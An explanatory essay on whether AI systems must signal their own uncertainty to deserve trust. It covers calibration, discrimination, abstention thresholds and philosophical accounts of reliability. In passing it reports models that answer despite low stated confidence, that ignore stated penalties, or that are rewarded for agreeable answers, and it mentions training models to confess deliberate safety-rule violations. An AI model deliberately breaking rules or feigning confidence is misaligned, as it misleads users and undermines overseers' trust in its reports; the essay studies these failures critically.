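# Can an AI system be trustworthy if it cannot say when it does not know?

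## Being right, knowing one's limits and giving reasons

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as whether people have good grounds to rely on it for its intended use, and other definitions are similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework many engineers follow, lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness, including reliability, security and transparency. The narrower requirement that a system be able to indicate when an answer may be wrong has drawn attention since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became a common source of information. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, observed that these models almost always sound confident, even when they are wrong.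 Researchers call a plausible false statement made with confidence a hallucination, and readers often cannot tell one from a correct answer by its style.

Suppose someone asks three acquaintances whether 1,001 is a prime number, meaning one divisible only by 1 and itself. Anna says no. She is right, since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, but she cannot say how sure she is, and she answers every question in the same even tone. Boris says he does not know. He answers perhaps half the questions people ask him, and those answers are nearly always right. Clara wrongly says yes. She argues clearly that 1,001 is odd, that 3 does not divide it because its digits add up to 2, that it does not end in 0 or 5, and that any number passing those tests must be prime.

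Answering correctly, assessing one's own answers and explaining them are three different abilities. Anna gives the listener the truth, but no way to tell it from her mistakes. Boris gives a warning, so the listener knows to ask elsewhere. Clara gives her steps, so the listener has somewhere to look for mistakes. A listener who follows those steps will notice that she never tried dividing by 7 and can correct her, but one who only admires the explanation will be worse off than with no answer.

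The theoretical paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a formal counterpart to Boris. It defines an AI system as one that either solves an instance of a task or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know", and it counts the system as accurate only if every answer it does give is correct. Boris comes close to that standard, while Anna may fall well short even if she gets more questions right in total. A program that abstained on every question would meet the standard too, so evaluating a system also requires measuring its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

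In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research ask for similar abilities in AI agents that people use as sources of knowledge. Such an agent should be competent in its field. It should also state its claims in a form that others could prove wrong, and record the evidence and tools behind each conclusion and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Clara does fairly well on this point, since anyone can test her claims by dividing by 7. Lastly, the agent should behave like a conscientious expert, which includes being truthful and honest about the limits of its knowledge. These abilities partly overlap. Marchal and colleagues count telling established fact from speculation as part of competence, and a system that can't do this is unlikely to judge its own answers well.

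Self-assessment can fail at two points. Li and colleagues distinguish self-knowledge, which is recognizing what the model does and does not know, from self-expression, which is conveying its knowledge faithfully in its answers. They cite findings that a model can hold a fact internally and still fail to state it. Similarly, a model may have a usable signal that an answer is shaky and still state the answer without qualification. Self-knowledge here means only information about which answers are likely to be right, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

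### Reliability, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliability is how often a source is right. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that change after release, follows the National Institute of Standards and Technology in describing it as correct operation over time under expected conditions. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy add a condition adapted from the work of Alvin Goldman, that a reliable agent would also succeed in relevant situations that never came up. This condition rules out success by luck. For example, a student who has memorised the answers to one old examination will score full marks on it but remain unreliable at the subject.

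A user relies on an answer by acting on it, which does not require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that a person who relies on something happening need only plan around the supposition that it will, which she can do even if she has doubts.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given context, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify such reliance. People can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* points out, using its own strict notion of accuracy, that a system may be accurate even though the available analysis fails to establish it, and that people may trust a system because of a mistaken analysis.

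Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as reliance plus some further factor, because trust can be betrayed and mere reliance can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose alarm clock breaks, who may be disappointed but has not been betrayed by the clock. Philosophers disagree about whether the further factor is goodwill, a moral commitment or something else. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated philosophical essay, proposes that a trustworthy person is competent in the matter at hand and would treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Reliance and reliability, by contrast, apply equally to people, things and forces of nature. On such demanding accounts of trustworthiness, present AI systems may not qualify, however capable they are. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that current AI cannot be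 morally trustworthy because it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons.

That dispute can stay open here. Someone who wants to know whether 1,001 is prime needs a source that deserves her reliance, whether or not it has goodwill towards her. Even to meet this weaker requirement, a source needs more than high average accuracy.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on the views of people who work with generative AI in banking, insurance and other industries, and reports the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. The outputs are usually right, but nobody can tell which ones are wrong, and without a reliable way to validate them the system is untrustworthy for practical purposes. A user who cannot identify the two wrong answers has to check all ten or accept the errors.

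An AI system's overall success rate can mislead a user about the one answer she has received. If the rate is 80%, her question is a random draw from the questions used to measure it, and she knows nothing else about it, she could reasonably give the answer a 0.8 probability of being right. But suppose that the system gets 98% of routine questions right and 26% of unusual ones, and that three quarters of the test questions were routine. Its overall success rate is still 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.80, although a user with an unusual question has only about a one in four chance of getting a right answer.

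She lacks a signal that varies from answer to answer. One such signal is the system's confidence, which is the probability it assigns, in numbers, words or internal signals, to its own answer being right. The usefulness of this signal depends on how well it matches how often the answers are right (calibration) and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

### How a language model produces an answer

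A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.70 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney", and the remainder to thousands of other continuations such as "a" or "located". Software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because this process repeats throughout an answer, the same question can produce different answers on different occasions.

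Developers shape the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. Marchal and colleagues note that the model also comes to store a vast amount of information about the world during this stage. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it on examples of good responses and reinforcing the responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

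Before its answer, a model may also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Imagining and building wise machines* that these reasoning steps join the text the model is working from, and so inform everything it produces afterwards. A chain of thought can look like Clara's explanation, but it may not be an accurate account of what produced the answer.

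The 0.70 on "Canberra" is a probability about which word comes next, not yet a measure of the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. After "In the old tale, the moon is made of", the word "cheese" deserves a high probability, even though the real moon is not made of cheese. If a mistake is common in the training text, the mistaken word can receive a high probability too. Post-training further weakens the link between probability and truth, because it raises the probability of responses that earned a reward, and people sometimes reward answers for being agreeable or well phrased.

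The same claim can be worded in many ways. "Canberra", "the city of Canberra" and "Canberra, although many people guess Sydney" all give the same answer, and the model divides its probability among them. The claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, which are far too many to list. A sentence's probability also tends to fall as it gets longer. If each of the ten words in a correct sentence has a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Much of that drop may reflect choices between equally good phrasings rather than doubt about the fact.

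A chain of thought can also make a word's probability misleading. If a model has written out Clara's reasoning and reached the words "so 1,001 is", it may give the next word, "prime", a probability close to 1. That probability measures how well "prime" fits the preceding reasoning, but the mistake is in that reasoning. Over a hundred fresh attempts, the same model might arrive at "prime" only thirty times, which would be a far better warning than the probability at the end of any one attempt.

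The probabilities may still indicate whether an answer is true. To find out, researchers have to compare the probabilities assigned to many answers with the share of those answers that were right.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and the rival view

One strong claim is that no source of answers deserves trust unless it knows the limits of its knowledge. Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Hardwig for a view that supports this: well-placed trust in a person's testimony rests on believing both that she is speaking truthfully and that she recognises the limits of her own expertise. Their own framework similarly requires a trustworthy agent to be honest about its limits, but they argue that an agent can meet this requirement by reliably marking those limits, whatever its internal states.

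The "8 out of 10" problem can be used to argue for the strong form. A user needs to know whether to believe this particular answer, and she cannot learn that from an average. Only the source can supply what is missing, so a source that cannot supply it does not deserve her reliance. Two of these steps can be disputed. An average may be good enough when it is very high or when little is at stake, and someone or something other than the source may be able to catch the errors. One enterprise modernisation practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* does not trust AI at all and expects trustworthiness to come from human validation, risk assessment and quality gates around the model.

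The weak form is that self-knowledge makes trust safer or more useful but is not required for it. Johnson and colleagues argue along these lines in an opinion article. They give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realises that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history than she does, and consults him. Daphne was already a good doctor, and recognising a gap in her knowledge leads her to seek help when her own skill is not enough. They argue that AI systems with similar habits would be safer, easier to understand and better at handling unfamiliar situations.

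A single kind of source that clearly deserves reliance but has no self-knowledge would refute the strong form of the claim, and an accurate thermometer seems to be one. The thermometer would not refute the weak form, whose truth depends on whether people make better decisions when a system signals uncertainty.

The thermometer example also suggests the rival view that tested reliability is enough. This view has its roots in reliabilism, the philosophical position that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. Marchal and colleagues also draw on reliabilism to allow that an AI system can yield justified outputs if it reliably tracks the truth, even without understanding it. This is compatible with their case for humility only because that case rests on what an agent does for the people who depend on it.

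Dorsch and Deroy defend a version of the rival view for AI, arguing that communicating reliability is enough. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines hundreds of pieces of data to score incoming reports of child mistreatment. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score; otherwise a human screener decides. In their view, a machine with moral feelings would not help the screener, because she needs to know whether the score is accurate.

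Yet their position is closer to the strong form than the slogan suggests. They take reliability to mean consistent competence and argue that a system can maintain it only by monitoring its own decisions, comparing them with an internal model and correcting itself. They also want the tool to assess itself case by case, by reporting how confident it is in each score. A screener should treat a score of 18 out of 20 differently when the tool is 80% confident in it than when it is 20% confident.

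The first measure they discuss, the F1 score, cannot meet the demand. It combines the share of cases flagged by a classifier in a test that were real with the share of real cases that it flagged. Like the average success rate, an F1 score describes the whole test and is the same for every new case, so it could never be 80% for one family and 20% for another. They also mention the per-case probabilities that some algorithms produce, which are the right kind of number, provided someone has checked them against outcomes.

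Dorsch and Deroy restrict their argument to systems trained on data for which the correct answers are known. The rival view is most persuasive for these systems, because developers can test them on the exact task they will perform. General-purpose language models largely fall outside this group. Users ask them about taxes, symptoms, half-remembered quotations and computer code, often in combinations that no test covered, so a score on a standard set of questions gives only a rough idea of how well a model will answer theirs.

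## When a confidence signal is needed, and how good it must be

Whether a user needs a confidence signal depends on how often the system is right on questions like hers, and on how much worse a wrong answer would be for her than no answer. A simple scoring rule combines the two and gives the confidence level above which a system should answer.

### The answering threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the stakes. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

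p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if the expected score for answering is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this condition into p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. A system should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. The penalty has the form it does so that the threshold equals t.

At t = 0 a wrong answer loses no points, as in an exam with no penalty for guessing, so even a wild guess is worth making. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a system needs more than nine right answers for each wrong one to gain points overall. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, start from the penalty instead. They call it λ and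 derive a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is again 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a program that sorts inputs into categories should reject an input instead of classifying it. The program should reject the input if the probability of the most likely category falls below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later research and distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. A useful confidence signal has to drop both when the input is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and when it is unlike anything in the training data, like a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet.

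Chow's rule needs a probability estimate that falls on the correct side of the threshold, but the estimate need not be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96, because the program should answer either way. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests its method on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category.

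### A hundred questions

With t = 0.9, a system that answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right earns 80 points and loses 20 × 9 = 180. Its total is −100, so a user with these stakes would be better off ignoring it.

Suppose the system reports a confidence of 0.8 with every answer. These reports are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers are right. But 0.8 is below the threshold, so the system must abstain on every question, and it scores 0. The user avoids a loss of 100 points but gets none of the 80 right answers. Like the even-toned Anna, this "flat" system sounds equally sure of every answer, though it also gives a number. The user would have learned just as much from one published figure for average accuracy.

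A "two-level" system also gets 80 of the 100 questions right, but it reports 0.98 confidence on 60 of them and 0.53 on the other 40. It is perfectly calibrated too, since on average 58.8 of the 60 answers and 21.2 of the 40 are right. It answers the 60 questions, abstains on the rest and scores 58.8 − 1.2 × 9 = 48. The flat system is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, so the 48 points come entirely from separating safer answers from riskier ones.

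*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage alongside selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. The two-level system has 60% coverage and 2% selective risk. The flat system gives no answers, so its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined.

How much the better signal is worth depends on the stakes. These are the average scores on the same 100 questions for different values of t:

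| t | Cost of a wrong answer | No signal, answers everything | Flat system (always 0.8) | Two-level system (0.98 or 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 55.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −1,900 | 0 | 0 |

When errors do little harm, every system answers every question and the confidence signal adds nothing. At t = 0.99, a confidence of 0.98 is too low, so the two-level system also has to abstain on every question. It does better at thresholds between these extremes, where some of its answers are safe enough to use and others are not.

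A more accurate system may not need a confidence signal. If t stays at 0.9 and accuracy rises to 95%, answering everything scores 95 − 5 × 9 = 50, so a user can benefit from relying on a system that reports nothing about its own limits. On this scoring, a source deserves reliance once its accuracy exceeds the threshold, which counts against the strong claim that no source deserves trust without self-knowledge.

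The weaker claim, that self-knowledge makes trust safer or more useful, still holds. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. Suppose also that the 95% system reports confidence of 0.99 on 80 questions and 0.79 on the other 20, and that these figures match its accuracy. If it answers only the 80, it gets 79.2 right and 0.8 wrong on average, and scores 72 instead of the 50 it would score by answering all 100.

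So far abstaining has carried no penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds one for refusing a question that the system had enough information to answer, because the user may then have to go to customer support or another system. If a wrong answer loses L points and such a refusal loses C, answering is worthwhile once p reaches (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. At 80% accuracy, the flat system should now answer everything and lose 100 points, because abstaining throughout would lose 200. The two-level system still abstains on its 40 doubtful questions and loses only 32 points overall.

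### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.80 to 0.85. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), for instance, uses 15 bins of equal width. The flat and two-level systems both have an expected calibration error of zero, so they cannot be distinguished by this measure.

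The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

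In the flat system, every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the two-level system, 58.8 of the 80 right answers (73.5%) have the higher confidence, and 18.8 of the 20 wrong answers (94%) have the lower. A randomly chosen right answer therefore has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.735 × 0.94 = 0.691. The two tie with probability 0.735 × 0.06 + 0.265 × 0.94 = 0.293. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.691 + 0.293/2, or about 0.84.

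AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the two-level system reported 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.98 and 0.53, its AUROC would still be 0.84, but every answer would exceed the threshold of 0.9, and the user would be back at −100. Its calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.17. A user therefore needs both a high AUROC and a low calibration error to apply the answering rule to the reported numbers.

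Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. A developer who has tested this overconfident system can replace 0.95 with 0.53 wherever it appears. Relabelling cannot help the flat system, because it gives every answer the same number, right or wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* evaluates confidence by AUROC partly because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when its order is informative.

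The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that value and the reported confidence, so lower is better. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* describes it as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a system gets its best expected score only by reporting its true probability of being right. The flat system scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the two-level system scores 0.111.

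The difference has a simple source, because the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each reported confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall accuracy, so it grows as a system separates its answers into groups with different success rates. Base uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. No confidence signal can change it.

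Both systems have zero miscalibration. The flat system also has zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.16. The two-level system has a resolution of 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.53 − 0.8)² = 0.049, and subtracting this from 0.16 gives a score of 0.111. The overconfident version, which reports 0.99 and 0.95, has the same resolution but adds 0.071 of miscalibration. Its score of 0.182 is worse than that of the flat system, which has no discrimination.

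None of these measures directly shows how useful a signal is to someone. The system with 95% accuracy and confidences of 0.99 and 0.79 also has an AUROC of about 0.84. At t = 0.9, its signal adds 22 points to the best score available without it, while one with the same AUROC adds 48 points at 80% accuracy.

### The cost in right answers

Discrimination is often moderate when language models answer factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published measurements and finds that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies.

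Those two models are now old, but some newer measurements look similar. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50 beforehand, which is chance, to 0.79 afterwards. Answering first helped modestly on factual recall. That makes sense, because working through a calculation can expose a difficulty, whereas writing down a half-remembered date adds little evidence about whether it is right.

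Confidence signals can be much better on narrower tasks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that make decisions of a fixed type and found AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. One of them, Jev, made 6 errors in the 819 Portuguese answers it gave with confidence of at least 0.97.

Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to show the effect of moderate discrimination. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and assigned each a confidence value. The right answers tended to get higher values than the wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. They then adjusted the values until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining difficulty would come from the overlap. The resulting AUROC was 0.71. They then raised the confidence threshold for answering step by step and counted the remaining right and wrong answers.

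Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, a loss that Yona and colleagues call a "utility tax". Out of 100 questions, the system starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones and ends with 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. The 5% is a share of all the questions, and about 12% of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score 36 − 45 = −9. If it followed the answering rule at t = 0.9 instead, the distributions used in the simulation imply that it would answer only about 9 questions in 100 and score about 2 points.

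Yona and colleagues estimate that about 28% of correct answers are lost at an AUROC of 0.85, and that the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 were measured on real models, but the losses come from simulated confidences, and the paper explains in detail only how the simulation run at 0.71 was built.

AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers a system must discard to reduce its errors. The two-level system, with an AUROC of 0.84, discards 26.5% of its right answers, close to the simulated figure for 0.85. But it cuts wrong answers from 20 to 1.2 per 100 questions, because it gives hardly any of them its higher confidence level. A system with the same AUROC but more evenly spread errors would have to discard more right answers to achieve the same reduction. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers kept against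 errors allowed.

They conjecture from these figures that language models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. The second ability may be inherently hard to improve. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors. The models that make fewer errors do so by declining more often, and no model comes close to combining many right answers with few wrong ones.

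Yona and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from this activity whether a statement is true. Probes that work on one kind of question often fail on another, and some false answers come with high internal confidence, so no threshold on that confidence would catch them. Researchers have also trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but this training did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally.

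An opponent can reply that models contain the information needed for a confidence signal, but present methods extract it badly. Training favors representing what is true because this helps models predict text, and better probes may find more signal. Yona and colleagues agree that the search is worthwhile and could ease the trade-off, but they doubt that a single internal representation of truth covers the enormous number of rarely mentioned facts.

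The published AUROCs cannot settle this disagreement, because they measure only existing methods, and nobody has proved that 0.85 is a ceiling. The failures of probes and confession training likewise show only the limits of those particular methods. Still, a developer choosing a system today has to rely on existing signals, and on obscure facts a system using them will either give many wrong answers or withhold many correct ones. Yona and colleagues would avoid that choice by letting models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge, an idea they call faithful uncertainty.

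### Scores based on decisions

Several research groups have built measures that score confidence by the decisions it leads to. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same answering rule but average the score over imagined users with every value of t from 0 to 1. Each user accepts an answer if the reported confidence s is at least her own t. A right answer earns 1 point from each user who accepts it, so its average score is s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points for each of those users, so its average score is s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm.

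This formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer scores −1.4 at a confidence of 0.9, −3.6 at 0.99 and −5.9 at 0.999, while a right answer scores at most 1. Wu and colleagues prove that a system maximises its expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The flat system from the example scores 0.48 and the two-level system 0.61. The scores are closer than at t = 0.9 because the average includes users with little at stake, who do equally well with either system.

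Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to state a confidence with each answer. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but below zero on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. The SimpleQA scores ranged from −0.48 to −3.86, which means that users who acted on the stated confidence would on average have done worse than users who never consulted the model.

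The score also distinguishes models that look similar on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers with a confidence close to 1.

Wu and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence numbers for five of the models on a separate set of questions. Calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 61–89% to 6% or less, and all five scores rose to about zero. Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence but left users very little to act on. Llama 3.3, which got 19.4% of the questions right, scored 0.024 after recalibration. A system with the same accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.194 for every answer would have scored 0.020.

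*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) derives a confidence signal from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The paper proposes a score called EURO, which runs from 0 for the worst possible decisions to 1 for the best. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) explains that EURO drops the assumption that abstaining always earns 0. EURO's only adjustable quantity is the net benefit of correctly abstaining, so researchers can compare signals separately for low, medium and high stakes.

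The benchmark by Lei and colleagues gives each question its own penalty for a wrong answer, so that a wrong drug dose counts for more than a mistake in an algebra exercise. Half of its 15,000 questions lack a proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise, and the right response is to decline. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735). The ranking depends on the mix of questions and on the penalties, which Lei and colleagues obtained by having language models compare the questions four at a time. The main comparison recorded only whether a model answered or refused, so it tests that decision but doesn't measure how good the model's confidence was.

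A model may have a usable confidence signal and still not act on it. Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them abstain. The models still answered almost every question, even when their stated confidence was far below the threshold for answering. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect.

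*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found more responsiveness in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With no stated threshold, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%, which would be the right policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.63 points. When given a threshold, the model took it into account but gave its own confidence too little weight. The form of the request may explain part of the difference between these results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding that an instruction to abstain affects behaviour more than the size of the penalty does.

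Software outside the model can apply the rule for it. Wang and colleagues did this by discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a program would get by abstaining on every question.

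## Whether a reliable source must know that it is reliable

Software outside a model can use the model's confidence scores to discard its low-confidence answers. The model is useful in this arrangement even though the people who set the threshold, rather than the model, know how reliable the scores are. Many philosophers have held that a knower must itself know the limits of its reliability. Asking whether the person relying on the source could have that knowledge instead changes how one assesses their arguments.

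### Plato on knowing what one knows

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as self-knowledge, by which he means knowing what one knows and does not know. A person with this knowledge could also judge what other people know. Socrates asks whether such knowledge is possible and what good it would do.

Socrates doubts that there can be a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge, because other abilities have an object outside themselves. Sight, for example, sees colours, and nobody has a kind of sight that sees no colour but sees itself and other sights. He does not claim to have ruled out such knowledge, though, and he grants that it is possible for the sake of argument.

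Plato's Socrates has more serious doubts about whether a general knowledge of knowledge would be useful. A person knows about health through medicine and about harmony through music. Someone with only a general knowledge of knowledge could tell that he knew something, but not what he knew, and he could not tell a doctor from an impostor. To test a doctor, he would have to ask about health and disease and judge the answers, and Socrates concludes that only another doctor could do that.

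Patients do face this problem. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) cites Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she had never been to medical school. But Socrates overlooks a test that requires no medical training. Anyone who can recognise a recovery can count how many of a doctor's patients recover and compare the result with other doctors' results. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by marking their answers to questions with known answers.

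Socrates is more convincing when he argues that assessing knowledge depends on the subject. The probes of models' internal activity described earlier often fail on a new kind of question, perhaps because models have no general knowledge of knowledge for the probes to detect.

Socrates then imagines a city in which everyone has the ability that Critias describes. They would detect anyone who falsely claimed to be a pilot, doctor or general, and they would be healthier and safer and have better shoes. Socrates still doubts that they would be happy, since happiness requires knowledge of good and evil. But a person with a practical question can settle for less and would be glad just to know whom to ask.

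The *Charmides* ends with a puzzle. Knowing that we do not know something seems to require knowing, in some way, a thing we do not know at all, and Socrates says that nothing could be more irrational. We can resolve the puzzle by separating a question from its answer. Boris, the acquaintance who said he didn't know whether 1,001 is prime, understands the question well enough to see that he cannot answer it.

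In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates looks for someone wiser than himself. The poets say many fine things but do not understand what they mean. Plato's *Meno* discusses whether a right answer is worth less without such understanding. The craftsmen in the *Apology* impress Socrates more because they know things he does not. But each of them, because he is good at his craft, also thinks he is very wise in other important matters, and Socrates finds that this folly obscures their wisdom.

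A shoemaker who knows his craft but wrongly believes he also understands law and war is an excellent source on shoes. His overconfidence does no harm to customers who ask him only about shoes, but those who ask about law or war will get bad advice, given just as confidently. Someone has to know the limits of his expertise, but that could be the customer.

### The case that reliability is enough

Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a person can know something without knowing that her way of forming beliefs is reliable. A small child who sees a dog in the garden knows that it is there, although she has no opinion about the reliability of eyesight. If she first had to establish that her eyes were reliable, she would need another faculty to check them, then another to check that one, and she would never know anything.

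Philosophers often illustrate the view with the chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks into males and females. She is nearly always right but cannot say how. (Real chicken-sexers can describe some of the features they look for, so the example is idealised.) A reliabilist says that she knows which chicks are male. A farmer who has bought her chicks for years and seen which grew up to lay eggs also has good reason to rely on her, whatever she thinks of her own skill. If he brings her ducklings, his records no longer apply, and one of them must notice that these birds are different.

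In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, set out its central claim: a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. The theory is a response to the opacity of large programs, whose steps no human could check one by one. Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability elsewhere and name four sources of it:

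- verification and validation, which test whether a program does what its designers intended and whether its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the theory to defend opaque programs in medicine. Critics of such programs often want a second program to make the first interpretable, for instance by showing that a mole's size, shape and colour led to a diagnosis of melanoma. Durán and Jongsma object that the second program is also opaque, that it may ignore variables that mattered, and that a doctor has no independent reason to believe its account. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, replies that Durán and Jongsma fail to distinguish different kinds of opacity and so underrate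 what these second programs can do.

The objection applies to a system's reports about its own reliability, however strong or weak it is against explanations. "I am 98% sure" is another output, and a stranger has no more reason to believe it than to believe the answer it accompanies until someone has checked many such reports against whether the answers were correct. So even a source with excellent self-knowledge needs a track record before anyone else can use that self-knowledge.

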